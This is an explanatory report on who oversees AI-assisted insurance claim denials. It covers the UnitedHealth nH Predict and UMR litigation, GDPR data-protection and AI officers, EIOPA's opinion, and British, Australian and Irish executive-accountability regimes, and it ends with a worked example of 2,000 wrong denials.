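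Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the plaintiffs' claims because federal Medicare law overrides many state-law claims against Medicare Advantage insurers. He let them continue with a claim for breach of contract and a related claim that the insurer had not acted in good faith. UnitedHealth had stated in its "evidence of coverage", the document describing what a member's plan includes, that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. A court can decide whether the company kept that promise without applying Medicare's standards for coverage.

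The resulting case is narrower than the headlines about it suggest. Tunheim later confirmed that the contract claims cover only breaches of that document. The central issue is who made the decisions, and even a correct denial could break the promise if software made the decision. As in the Cigna case, the insurer's own description of its review process allowed the plaintiffs to bring their claims. Insurers could respond by promising less in future documents, but Medicare would still require a health professional to review medical denials.

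UnitedHealth asked to start with only the named plaintiffs and determine whether it had used nH Predict in place of doctors in their cases. The court refused. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota then ruled on what the company had to disclose and gave it 21 days to comply (*Order*, 9 March 2026).

| Subject | UnitedHealth must hand over | The judge did not require |
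|---|---|---|
| Policies and training | Records on skilled nursing claims since January 2017 | Records on rehabilitation hospitals and long-term care hospitals |
| The tool | Its development goals and expected benefits, its developers' names, and whether the company designed it to supplant doctors' decisions | Its source code, data, rules and medical guidelines |
| Money | Savings the company expected on care after hospital when it bought naviHealth | The company's overall value, revenue and profits |
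| Staff incentives | Evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |
| Internal oversight | The AI Review Board's work on nH Predict, and its members' names | – |
| Investigations | Records of government inquiries into AI in these claims | Internal investigations of other AI tools |
| Reviewers | Names and contact details of the staff involved in ending cover for 300 members | The same details for the whole proposed class |

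Without the code and data, the plaintiffs will have trouble testing nH Predict's accuracy, but they should learn much more about the people who worked with it. Records from before July 2019 could show whether managers changed the staff's targets when the tool arrived, and the plaintiffs can ask individual reviewers what happened when they disagreed with a prediction. The judge settled on 300 members' cases because UnitedHealth had objected that naming everyone involved would mean identifying thousands of current and former employees.

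By August 2026 the parties were arguing over money. The plaintiffs want compensation for overpaid premiums, arguing that a policy without the promised review by clinicians was worth less than members paid for it. This argument would not require a member to show that a particular denial was wrong. On 10 August UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally bars lawsuits over prices a company has filed with a regulator. In the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), filed a week later, the plaintiffs objected that the deadline for new defences had passed more than a year earlier. They also wanted the chance to find out what the company had told regulators about its practices.

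### Denials with no reviewer

The Department of Labor's bulk-denial case against UMR ended without a ruling on what ERISA requires. UMR, another UnitedHealth subsidiary, processes claims for employers' self-funded plans. The US Department of Labor (2023) described it as the country's largest such administrator, serving more than five million people, and sued it over how it handled two types of claim.

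Federal law requires health plans to judge an emergency by what a "prudent layperson", someone with average medical knowledge, would reasonably have feared from the symptoms. The US Department of Labor's *Complaint* (2023) alleges that for about 371 plans, UMR instead compared the final diagnosis with a list of codes, and denied the claim without looking at anything else if no code on the bill was on the list.

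A final diagnosis can't show whether a claim meets the legal test, which depends on what the patient had good reason to fear. Suppose a man goes to hospital at night with crushing chest pain, and the doctors find acid reflux. The diagnosis code records only the reflux. A reviewer who checked the software's work by confirming that the code was missing from the list would approve the denial every time. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would need to see the man's symptoms and know the legal test.

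The other type was urine drug screening. The plans covered screening that was medically necessary, but the department alleged that UMR denied every such claim from August 2015 to August 2018 without applying any standard. UMR then began paying for screens done in emergency rooms and urgent care centres, after finding that appeals had overturned 98% of the emergency-room denials. According to the department, it kept denying all the others.

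The department also alleged that in October 2019 UMR changed the reason it gave for these refusals from a lack of medical necessity to a request for more records from the doctor. The new reason would have made a blanket refusal look to patients like a paperwork problem. A law that requires human review only of medical-necessity denials could miss claims relabelled in this way.

UMR asked the judge to dismiss the case and never filed a formal answer to these allegations. It settled in February 2025, and the judge signed the settlement on 19 March, as reported in Law360's *Consent Order Worth More Than $20M Resolves Suit Against TPA* (2025). Under the US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's *Consent Order and Judgment* (2025), UMR neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing. The main terms were:

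- total payments of at least $20.25 million
- $68.85 for each eligible drug-screening claim, or up to $172.12 for patients who could prove they had paid more
- new decisions on emergency claims for UMR's current clients, and refunds of up to $353.22 per claim for patients whose employers had left UMR
- a civil penalty of 10% of the drug-screening payments

UMR could charge the payments, but not the administrative costs, to the employers' plans. There is some logic to this, because the plans would have paid the claims if UMR had approved them, and had kept the money. But it meant that UMR, the company accused of making the bad decisions, paid only a small part of the total. If the payments came to the minimum, the penalty could not exceed about $2 million.

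UMR said it had stopped using both methods and promised not to return to them unless the law changed, in which case it must give the department 60 days' notice. The settlement doesn't specify who should review a denial, or how.

### What the companies counted

Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had handled, so a reviewer who stopped to question a denial would have looked slower. If STAT's account is right, naviHealth's staff had a target for keeping patients' stays close to the predicted length, and a reviewer who extended a stay would have moved away from it. There is no public evidence that either company measured how many wrong denials its reviewers corrected.

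Agreeing was also less work than disagreeing. A PxDx doctor could sign 50 denials at once, but to disagree with one, the doctor presumably had to pick out the doubtful claim and look for information that wasn't on the screen. Extra effort alone discouraged corrections in the experiment on AI-suggested labels, and the companies' alleged working conditions would probably have discouraged them further.

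For small claims, a strict review rule may help patients mainly by making denials too expensive to issue, rather than by having reviewers catch mistakes. Cigna's nerve test is an example. If reviewing a file properly costs $200 and the claim is worth $135, an insurer required to do so will usually do better to pay. The rule would also lead insurers to pay for some unnecessary tests. Its effect on denials will weaken if AI makes files cheaper to read, and it offers little protection to someone whose rehabilitation costs thousands of dollars.

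### What court cases leave out

When a reviewer catches a wrong recommendation to deny a claim, the patient receives an approval and has no reason to sue. Lawsuits can therefore reveal failures of review in detail, but they can't show what share of these errors reviewers catch, even at the companies being sued.

The three cases are also connected. UnitedHealth owns both naviHealth and UMR, and Muney said that his team had built a bulk-denial system at UnitedHealthcare before he joined Cigna. Insurance executives told ProPublica that similar systems had existed throughout the industry, but nobody has published a count. All three cases concern American health insurance, so they are weak evidence about how adjusters review claims for damage to homes or cars.

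The Lokken plaintiffs' 300 cases could become the best evidence so far, if the lawyers choose them at random and also obtain the patients' files. Experts could then compare the prediction, the patient's condition and what the reviewer did. But UnitedHealth had moved to end cover in all 300 cases, so the sample would leave out the cases in which human review worked, where cover continued because a reviewer rejected the predicted date.

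## Data-protection officers and AI officers in insurers

Outsiders learned about Cigna's monthly scorecards and naviHealth's alleged length-of-stay target from journalists. Someone inside an insurer could question such arrangements before they harm anyone, and in Europe this is partly the data-protection officer's job. Some insurers also appoint an AI officer, whose duties are largely up to the insurer.

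### Which insurers need a data-protection officer

The GDPR requires an organisation to appoint a data-protection officer in three situations, which EDPB's *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024) sets out:

- It is a public authority or body.
- Its core activities require it to monitor people regularly and systematically on a large scale.
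- Its core activities involve large-scale use of especially sensitive data, such as health data, or of data about criminal convictions.

A health insurer needs a data-protection officer because it can't decide claims without medical information. A motor insurer that tracks its customers' driving through an app needs one because of the monitoring, and one that handles thousands of injury claims probably needs one because of the health data. A small insurer of household goods has the best argument for not appointing one, but the EU data-protection authorities' 2017 guidelines give an insurance company's ordinary use of customer data as an example of large-scale processing.

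National law can add to the GDPR's requirements for data-protection officers. Germany also requires one at most firms where at least 20 people regularly work on automated processing of personal data. Britain kept the GDPR's articles on these officers after leaving the EU.

The officer may be an employee or an outside contractor, and several companies in a group can share one officer if each can easily reach the officer. The insurer must publish the officer's contact details, so a claimant can write to the officer directly.

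### Protection from the employer

An insurer's data-protection officer may have to criticise the company that pays them, so Article 38 of the GDPR forbids the insurer to instruct the officer on how to do the job. A claims director, for example, can't tell the officer to conclude that a new tool is low-risk. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management, and the insurer must provide enough resources and involve the officer in data-protection issues in good time.

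An insurer may not dismiss or penalise its data-protection officer for doing the job. In *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that this ban covers any decision that ends the officer's duties, puts the officer at a disadvantage or amounts to a penalty. Cancelling a bonus because the officer criticised a fraud model could therefore break the rule. Officers who are contractors have the same protection as employees.

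An insurer can still remove an officer who lacks the necessary skills or neglects the work. Member states may give officers more protection from dismissal than the GDPR does, and Germany generally requires "just cause". But member states can't protect an officer who is unable to act independently.

These rules don't prevent indirect pressure. One national authority told the EDPB that officers who don't control their own budget may hesitate to criticise for fear of cuts.

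### What the officer does when a claims model arrives

Before a health insurer uses prediction software like that in the earlier rehabilitation example, it will almost certainly have to carry out a data-protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people whose data it uses. The insurer writes the assessment and must ask its data-protection officer for advice on it.

Some of the officer's questions will concern the data, such as whether the software needs a patient's full medical history. Others should concern the reviewer. If the vendor describes the product as "decision support", the officer can compare that description with a nurse's working day:

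- Can the nurse open the surgeon's letter, or does the screen show only a summary?
- Does a manager have to approve an extension but not a refusal?
- How many files does the insurer expect each nurse to finish in a shift?
- Does agreement with the prediction affect a nurse's pay or appraisal?

The answers largely determine whether the nurse's involvement is meaningful, and so whether the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions apply. The officer might advise the insurer to show nurses the surgeon's letter before the prediction and to let them extend cover without a manager's approval.

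Management can reject this advice, but the 2017 guidelines recommend that it record its reasons, which gives the officer some influence even without a vote. If a regulator later investigates, management will find it hard to defend a memo saying that nurses would not be shown the surgeon's letter because reading it slowed them down.

If the assessment shows a high risk that the insurer can't reduce, the insurer must consult the data-protection authority before it starts using the software. The officer is the authority's contact point for this consultation and for later inquiries.

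Once the software is in use, the officer monitors it. Article 39, as quoted by the CJEU, includes the assignment of responsibilities, staff training and audits in this work. The officer might ask the auditors to check whether nurses open the surgeon's letter, and whether experts find errors in the refusals that nurses confirmed. The same article requires officers to take account of risk, so they should spend more time on software that helps end hospital cover than on software that sorts the post.

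Data-protection law doesn't guarantee claimants the right medical or contractual answer, so a data-protection officer may have nothing to object to if a nurse reads the whole file and still gets the decision wrong.

### Why the officer doesn't decide

The officer has to check independently why and how the insurer uses personal data. An officer who had chosen the rehabilitation software would later have to audit it, and would have a reason to overlook its faults. The GDPR also makes the insurer responsible for complying with the law, so the insurer can't excuse an unlawful tool by saying that its officer approved it.

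The drawback is that an officer can be overruled even when they are right. They can warn the board and speak to the regulator, but they can't stop the launch. A veto would help in that case, but it would make the officer partly responsible for every tool they allowed.

Under its previous government, Britain considered a different compromise. A bill that lapsed before the 2024 election would have replaced the data-protection officer with a "senior responsible individual" from the organisation's senior management. Someone that senior could more easily have stopped a project, but would have been less independent of the people who wanted it.

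### Whether one person can hold both jobs

An insurer that wants an AI officer may first consider its data-protection officer, who already knows the systems and reads the impact assessments. The GDPR allows a data-protection officer to have other duties if they don't create a conflict of interests, and X-FAB is the leading case on what counts as a conflict.

The employee in that case, FC, chaired the works council, the elected body representing employees at the German company X-FAB. In 2015, X-FAB and other companies in its group also made him their data-protection officer. They removed him in December 2017 at the request of the data-protection authority in the state of Thuringia, and repeated the dismissal in May 2018, after the GDPR began to apply. FC sued to keep the post and won in the first two courts. X-FAB argued that the two roles were incompatible.

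The CJEU ruled that a data-protection officer's having another job is not in itself a conflict of interest, but the officer can't have duties that involve "determining the objectives and methods of processing personal data". National courts must judge this case by case, looking at how the organisation works and its internal policies. Germany's Federal Labour Court applied this test in June 2023 and ruled that FC couldn't be both data-protection officer and works council chair, because a works council decides what employee data it needs and how to use it.

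The test depends on what the AI officer actually does. The answers below apply it to duties that an insurer might assign.

| AI officer's duty | Could the data-protection officer take it on? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a register of AI tools | Probably | The register records decisions that other people made. |
| Training reviewers about automation bias | Probably | Raising awareness is close to the officer's existing duties. |
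| Chairing a committee that advises on new tools | Perhaps | It depends on whether managers treat the advice as a decision. |
| Choosing a claims model and the data it uses | No | The officer would be determining the methods. |
| Setting the fraud score at which payment stops | No | The officer would be deciding how the insurer uses claimants' data. |
| Meeting a target for savings from AI | Almost certainly not | The target would give the officer a reason to overlook problems. |

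A data-protection officer could therefore also serve as AI officer at an insurer where the AI officer only coordinates and advises. If the AI officer launches products, the insurer needs two people. At Hippo, the chief product officer chairs the AI committee, and someone in that job would be a poor choice of data-protection officer under European law.

Even when one person can lawfully hold both posts, one job takes time away from the other. The EDPB has recommended updating the 2017 guidelines to cover the roles that officers may take on under the EU's newer digital laws.

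### How EIOPA divides the work

A data-protection officer covers only part of what can go wrong with a claims model. EIOPA's opinion divides the rest among functions that insurers already have. The most detailed public breakdown is in the draft, EIOPA's *Consultation Paper on Opinion on Artificial Intelligence Governance and Risk Management* (2025). Cimini's *La governance del rischio AI nell'opinion di EIOPA* (2025) describes much the same division in the final version. The last column applies this division to the rehabilitation software.

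| Who | Task under EIOPA's opinion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Board (the "administrative, management or supervisory body") | Answer for the use of AI across the company and understand its risks | Ask how many wrong refusals the insurer will accept |
| Compliance and audit | Check that the use of AI follows all applicable laws | Test a sample of refusals against the policy terms |
| Data-protection officer | Check that AI systems handle personal data lawfully | Ask whether nurses have a real say |
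| Actuarial function | Control the AI systems within its own remit | Check whether faster refusals distort estimates of future claims |
| AI officer or committee (optional) | Advise the other functions and coordinate their work | Make sure that someone acts on the auditors' findings |

Actuaries use past payments to estimate how much money the insurer must set aside for claims. If new software refuses more claims or pays them sooner, payments no longer follow the old pattern. An actuary may therefore notice a jump in refusals before claims staff report it.

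The draft states that the data-protection officer "should ensure" that AI systems process personal data lawfully. This fits awkwardly with the GDPR, because an adviser with no power to decide can't ensure that. Cimini describes the officer's task as verifying, which is closer to the GDPR.

None of these entries makes anyone specifically responsible for how many wrong denials the reviewers catch. Compliance could confirm that a nurse signed every refusal, and the data-protection officer could confirm that she had access to the file. The software could still be wrong in 8% of cases without anyone measuring it. This is perhaps the best reason to appoint an AI officer, provided the job includes measuring the share of wrong denials that reviewers catch.

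The draft also suggests that closer human oversight can compensate when an insurer can't fully explain how software for images or text reached its answer. That puts a heavy burden on reviewers, because an adjuster who can't tell why the software classified a dent as old needs good photographs and time to examine them. An extra signature wouldn't replace either. In the final opinion, EIOPA also expects insurers to set up escalation procedures, so an adjuster who keeps seeing the same mistake should have someone to report it to.

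### Whether the opinion adds to the law

EIOPA maintains that its opinion creates no new requirements. Insurance Europe, the federation of national insurers' associations, disputed this at the draft stage in its *Response to EIOPA consultation paper on its Opinion on AI governance* (2025). It argued that the draft's repeated use of "should" could turn suggestions into obligations. It wanted EIOPA to link each expectation to a specific law, and to delete any that it could not link or label them as optional.

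Insurance Europe also argued that executives, rather than the board, should define and communicate the company's AI policy, because the board generally has an oversight role. It wanted EIOPA to accept that people can oversee a system as a whole without checking each result, and intervene only in "material decisions or anomalies". Much would then depend on who decides what is material, since a €300 refusal that is minor to an insurer may matter to the claimant.

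According to DLA Piper's *AI and insurance* (2025), EIOPA replied that "should" is its usual wording for guidance and isn't binding. EIOPA also confirmed that insurers can use their existing risk-management systems, so they don't need a separate structure for AI.

Insurance Europe is right that guidance can have practical force without being law. EIOPA's opinion is formally addressed to national supervisors, but Cimini considers insurers its real audience. EIOPA plans to review after two years how supervisors are applying the opinion, which gives supervisors a reason to ask insurers about it. An insurer could decline to follow a recommendation worded as "should", but it would probably have to explain how else it meets the underlying law.

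By contrast, the Actuarial Association of Europe praised the same draft in *EIOPA Consultation* (2025) for avoiding unnecessary additional requirements. After EIOPA published the opinion, a working group of the association welcomed its division of roles, including the part for actuaries, in the *AAE Note on EIOPA's Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025). Actuaries have an interest in the opinion because it confirms their place in overseeing AI. BETTER FINANCE, which represents life-insurance policyholders, also supported the draft and asked for effective human oversight and ways for customers to seek redress.

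Cimini's criticism is nearly the opposite of the industry's. He thinks the final opinion organises existing rules more than it advances them. He seems right about reviewers, because the opinion does not set their caseload, the order in which they see the evidence or a test of accuracy. EIOPA had considered detailed guidance on particular uses of AI but chose general principles, partly because detailed rules would have cost insurers more and taken longer to write. It acknowledged that the principles might be too vague for some uses.

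### The American bulletin and rules elsewhere

The closest American counterpart to EIOPA's opinion is the model bulletin on insurers' use of AI that the NAIC adopted in December 2023. It takes effect in a state only when that state's regulator issues it. Like the opinion, it explains how existing insurance law applies to AI.

Under the bulletin, each insurer should keep a written programme for using AI responsibly in decisions that affect consumers. Senior managers are responsible for the programme and answer to the board or one of its committees. The insurer should define who has authority over what, and may set up a committee with members from claims, actuarial work, data science, compliance and law. A regulator can ask to see the programme during an examination.

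American insurers, like European ones, can therefore comply without an AI officer. The main difference is that the bulletin creates no equivalent of the data-protection officer. An insurer may ask a compliance manager to criticise its claims software, but the bulletin does not forbid the insurer to instruct or dismiss that manager.

Several other jurisdictions require a named person to be responsible for privacy, but their main AI rules do not require every insurer to appoint an AI officer.

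| Place | Named person for privacy | Responsibility for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec | The head of the organisation by default, who can delegate the role in writing | People can put their case against a fully automated decision to an employee able to review it |
| Canada (federally regulated insurers) | Someone accountable for compliance with the federal privacy act, where that act applies | From May 2027, each model, including AI models, should have an owner, which may be a team |
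| Singapore | At least one person in every organisation | The financial regulator proposed in November 2025 that boards and senior managers oversee AI risk |
| South Korea | A privacy officer | The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires human oversight of "high-impact" AI |

Quebec's default is unusual because it makes the most powerful person in a company responsible for privacy. That person can stop a bad claims tool, but usually also decides how the company uses data, which would be a conflict of interests under X-FAB.

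### What regulators found when they checked

In 2023, 25 European authorities examined whether data-protection officers had the position that the GDPR requires. Most of the evidence came from questionnaires completed by 15,108 organisations and 2,382 officers. Some authorities also opened formal investigations. The EDPB published the combined results in January 2024. Because the number of replies varied widely between countries, it calculated percentages for each country and then took their median or average.

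| Subject | Finding |
|---|---|
| Time | In the median country, 46% of officers worked full time in the role |
| Sharing | In the median country, 34% served several organisations |
| Impact assessments | In the median country, 70% of respondents had officers monitor them; in the lowest, 31% |
| Part in decisions | In the median country, 17% of respondents said the officer helped decide how to process personal data |
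| Seniority | In seven countries, more than 20% of respondents said the officer belonged to top management |
| Reporting | In four countries, at least 30% of respondents said they didn't expect the officer to report to top management |
| Retaliation | Between 0% and 4.35% of respondents, depending on the country, reported a dismissal or penalty |

The figures on seniority and reporting show that some officers are too far from top management for their warnings to reach it, while others are part of it and may be checking their own decisions. Up to 15 of the authorities saw likely conflicts of interest or risks to officers' independence.

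The result on impact assessments matters most for claims software, because the assessment is the officer's best chance to question the reviewer's role before launch. In some organisations, officers draft or carry out the assessments themselves. An officer who has written that nurses will have "full discretion" is in a weak position to report a year later that the nurses never had it.

An outside officer with 20 client companies has on average one working day a month for each. That may be enough time to answer letters, but probably not to read logs from a claims system and interview the people who use it.

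These figures may understate the problem, because most replies came from organisations describing their own compliance. Only 12 admitted to lacking an officer the law required, and the EDPB thought it highly unlikely that this reflected the real extent of the problem. The low figure for retaliation has the same weakness, since few companies would report punishing an officer for doing the job.

Ten authorities found the overall results positive or satisfactory, while four considered awareness and compliance low or insufficient. The Austrian authority surveyed eleven banks and found that they took the role very seriously. The report has no separate figures for insurers.

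Organisations that break the rules on data-protection officers risk fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Belgian authority issued eight decisions about them between 2020 and 2023. One concerned a company whose officer also headed compliance, risk management and audit. That case is relevant to insurers that might give one person several of the roles in EIOPA's list.

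### Whether these officers change outcomes

The data-protection authorities for Ireland, Latvia, Malta and the EU's own institutions reported that organisations generally follow their officer's advice. This is the most encouraging evidence in the EDPB's report, but it comes from the respondents' own accounts. The survey also couldn't detect whether officers had learned to give only advice that managers would accept.

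No published study appears to have measured whether data-protection officers reduce wrongful insurance denials, or whether they lead insurers to give reviewers more time and authority. A simple comparison of insurers with and without an officer would be misleading, because the insurers that must appoint one handle more sensitive data. Germany created a possible natural experiment in 2019, when it raised its staff threshold for appointing an officer from 10 people to 20. Researchers could compare small firms that then dropped the role with similar firms that kept it. They would learn little about insurers, though, since most insurers need an officer under the GDPR anyway.

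There appears to be no such study of AI officers either. Their powers differ so much between firms that an average effect might not mean much. A more useful study would follow specific changes that an officer proposed, such as showing nurses the surgeon's letter first, and measure what share of planted errors reviewers caught before and after each change.

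## Executives who answer personally for automated claims decisions

A data-protection officer who finds that nurses have no time to read the surgeon's letter can only warn the board, while the executive who runs the claims department can give the nurses more time. In Britain, Australia and Ireland, such an executive can lose money or the right to do the job if the insurer breaks the rules and the executive didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it.

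### How the British regime works

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in 2016, in response to the financial crisis, and has covered insurers since December 2018. Two regulators enforce it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) deals mainly with how firms treat customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, with whether they are financially sound.

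An insurer needs the regulators' approval before it appoints someone to a top job such as chief executive or chief risk officer. It must also write a statement of responsibilities for each of these senior managers. The insurer itself checks staff below that level whose work could cause significant harm, and certifies every year that they are fit for the job.

If the insurer breaks a rule, a regulator can act against the senior manager in charge of that area who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that separate conduct rules require senior managers to take reasonable steps to keep their area under effective control and in line with regulation. A manager may delegate work, but only to a suitable person and with effective oversight. The regulators can fine a manager, criticise them publicly or ban them from senior jobs.

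The regulator has to prove that a senior manager failed to take reasonable steps. A 2013 law would have made senior managers prove that they had taken them, but Parliament changed it before that part took effect. Even so, a manager with no record of what they asked and decided is in a weak position.

### Which executive answers for a claims model

Several senior managers can answer for the same model. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall mainly on the chief operations officer, who normally runs the technology, while the chief risk officer normally runs the insurer's overall risk controls. The executive in charge of claims is still responsible for how customers' claims turn out, and the law firm thinks this executive is unlikely to escape blame by pointing to the other two.

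Britain's list of senior management roles has none specifically for claims, so each insurer's statements of responsibilities determine which executive answers for automated claims decisions. This may be the chief operations officer or a separate claims director.

During a parliamentary inquiry into AI, the FCA and PRA maintained their position that firms don't need a new senior manager for AI. There is a reasonable case for one, because it is easy to lose track of who is responsible for a model. A supplier builds it, the technology department installs it, one executive approves it and another runs the department that uses it. Each may assume that someone else has tested it.

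But an AI executive at a large insurer would answer for pricing, fraud detection, chatbots and claims without running any of them. The claims executive might then treat wrong denials as someone else's problem. For claims, the regulators' position seems better, as long as the written statements make clear who approves a model and who monitors it afterwards. An AI officer can coordinate that work without taking over the responsibility.

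### The call for guidance and the Mills Review

The Treasury Committee published its inquiry report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), on 20 January. The committee of MPs wanted regulators to abandon their "wait and see" approach, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026). It asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how consumer-protection rules apply to AI and what level of assurance the FCA expects from senior managers.

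The committee heard that some senior managers struggled to assess opaque AI tools, particularly their potential harm to consumers. It also seems to have heard that worries about personal liability were slowing the use of AI. According to HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026), some in the industry called it unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for systems they don't fully understand, but the FCA considered it reasonable to expect managers to understand them.

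TheCityUK, an industry body, reports in *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* that its members disagreed about what guidance they wanted. Some wanted non-binding worked scenarios, while others thought the FCA should clarify the rules only where there was evidence of a problem.

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, a departing executive director, to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030. The Mills Review, published on 6 July, concluded that the existing framework was still fit for purpose. It left the senior managers regime unchanged, but in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the law firm A&O Shearman says it expects the FCA to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI.

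Mondaq's *The Mills Review* sets out the review's five levels of AI autonomy. At the first, a person operates the AI and asks it for help. At the fourth, the AI acts and a person approves the key steps, while at the fifth the person only observes.

A nurse who signs each predicted discharge date is at the fourth level. If she signs every one within seconds, the insurer's chart still lists her as an approver, but she does little more than an observer would. The executive needs to know which role she actually performs, and the chart won't show it. The law firm Freshfields (2026) expects accountability and human oversight to become considerably more complex as systems become more autonomous.

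### What the October examples add

The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the committee on 13 October that the regulator was not asking for new powers over AI, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Six days later, the FCA published its own *AI in financial services* (2026), which collects good practice and areas for improvement and includes 20 short case studies.

The FCA's guidance warns that firms can rely too heavily on manual checks, which create a false sense of comfort while faults in the model remain, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). Review can also become a box-ticking exercise. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) says a firm that needs people to keep stepping in should consider changing the model or how it uses the model. An insurer whose adjusters correct the same invoice-reading error 40 times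 a month should therefore fix the software before it hires more adjusters.

Senior managers don't have to be technical specialists, but the FCA expects them to understand AI well enough to challenge how their department uses it. Good practice is for them to take responsibility for the risks from the design stage. Compliance, risk and audit staff should have the expertise to question a tool and the authority to intervene.

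The FCA found that some firms had launched tools before deciding who would govern them, so staff had no clear way to report problems. Others had accepted suppliers' assurances without testing them, according to National Law Review. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) adds that firms must extend their incident reporting to significant AI failures and near-misses. If an insurer catches a large batch of wrong denials just before sending the letters, that might count as a near-miss.

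Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) points out that the examples create no new requirements. The examples recommend clear triggers for escalating a problem, but each firm has to decide what is proportionate. A claims executive still has no minimum detection rate, no maximum caseload for reviewers and no definition of how much understanding is enough. The committee had asked what level of assurance the FCA expects. The executive now knows that a signature on every denial isn't enough, but still doesn't know whether catching 30% of wrong denials would be.

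### Plans to lighten the British regime

The government and the two regulators want to halve the regime's administrative burden. The plans are in the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), its April response to a consultation that drew 58 replies. It intends to:

- remove the certification regime from primary legislation, including the yearly renewal, and let the regulators design a replacement
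- let firms appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulators instead of waiting for approval
- repeal the detailed statutory rules on statements of responsibilities, so that regulators can set their own
- repeal the statutory duties to train staff on the conduct rules and report breaches of them

Most of this needs an Act of Parliament, which the government will introduce when parliamentary time allows. The regulators made a first round of changes to their own rules in April.

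The duty to take reasonable steps stays, and it will also bind managers whom the regulators haven't approved in advance. For claims models, the change to statements of responsibilities could matter most. If the regulators accept vaguer statements, they will find it harder to establish later who was in charge of a model. Replacing certification could also matter, because certification covers some of the people just below senior managers, the level at which someone decides how many files a reviewer must finish in a day.

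### Australia and Ireland

Australia goes further than Britain by listing claims handling as an executive responsibility. Its Financial Accountability Regime has covered banks since March 2024 and insurers since 15 March 2025. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises financial soundness, runs the regime jointly with the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which protects consumers.

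Under the Australian Government's *Financial Accountability Regime (Minister) Rules 2024*, the senior executive who manages claims handling at a general, life or private health insurer is an "accountable person". So are all board members and the executives who manage information systems, dispute resolution and programmes for compensating customers. Someone who only carries out a function is not an accountable person, so the regime doesn't cover the adjuster who signs a denial. Branches of foreign insurers have a different list, which has no separate entry for claims.

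APRA and ASIC's *Financial Accountability Regime* (2026) explains that the responsibilities of an insurer's accountable persons must together cover all of its operations. An insurer is therefore probably breaking the rules if no executive is responsible for its claims tool, even if the tool has made no mistakes. The insurer must register each accountable person, but the regulators don't approve them. The insurer declares that the person is suitable, and registration normally follows automatically after 21 days.

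Insurers must hold back at least 40% of an accountable person's variable pay for at least four years, and reduce that pay if the person fails in their duties. An executive with a bonus of A$300,000 would wait four years for A$120,000 of it. The rule exempts deferred amounts below A$50,000, so it doesn't affect bonuses under A$125,000. The delay suits claims work, because wrong denials can take years to come to light. But the insurer makes the initial decision on any reduction, and it may not want to draw attention to a failure.

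The regulators can also disqualify an accountable person, order an insurer to reallocate responsibilities and ask a court for civil penalties. The Australian Government's *Financial Accountability Regime Act 2023* creates no new right to sue, so a claimant can't take an executive to court for failing to take reasonable steps.

The Australian duty covers less than the British one. Executives must act honestly and with care, and take reasonable steps to prevent material breaches of certain laws and harm to the insurer's financial standing or reputation. A fault that wrongly denies thousands of claims might cause such a breach or such harm, though a single wrong denial rarely would.

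Star, Doherty and colleagues (2026) argue in *FAR is live* that the executive in charge of a function remains responsible for it when AI is used, and can't simply defer to an algorithm, because the regime warns against inappropriate delegation. They suggest that a person approve decisions that are serious or hard to reverse, and that people monitor the rest. Ending someone's rehabilitation cover would call for approval, while monitoring might be enough for a cracked windscreen. They note that most firms' accountability maps, the charts of who answers for what, haven't caught up with generative AI.

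Only larger insurers have to submit these maps, along with a written statement for each accountable person. The threshold is A$10 billion in assets for general and life insurers and A$3 billion for private health insurers. In June 2026 the regulators proposed to reduce the detail in the maps and require fewer updates. The government plans to go further and have insurers supply maps and statements only on request (APRA, 2026). The regulators have since scrapped two reporting requirements from 13 November, which eases the load on about 4,500 accountable people (Martin, 2026). An insurer that stops updating its map may save some work but could struggle to show who was responsible for a model on the day it failed.

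Ireland's Senior Executive Accountability Regime has applied to most insurers since July 2024, and to their non-executive directors since July 2025. It closely resembles the British regime. The Central Bank of Ireland approves people for senior roles, insurers set out those people's responsibilities in statements and a map, and each executive has a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their area.

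### Two thousand wrong denials

Suppose a British home insurer buys a claims model, and an update from the supplier causes it to treat the date of an earlier repair as the date of the damage. Over the next three months, the model proposes 30,000 denials, of which 2,000 are wrong for this reason. The adjusters confirm all 2,000. At an average of £900 a claim, customers are underpaid by £1.8 million.

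Few people would notice at first. If 5% of those customers complained, the insurer would receive about eight complaints a week, which staff could easily treat as unrelated.

A random audit of 100 denials a month would have exposed the fault much sooner. About one denial in 15 was affected, so each sample would have contained six or seven affected denials on average, with about a one in 1,000 chance of containing none. If the insurer had withdrawn the update after the first month's audit, about 1,300 of the 2,000 customers would have avoided a wrong denial.

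The FCA would first have to show that the insurer broke a rule, such as the one against unreasonably rejecting claims. It would then look at what each person did. They wouldn't formally have to prove their innocence, but each would need evidence.

| Who | What they would need to show | What would count against them |
|---|---|---|
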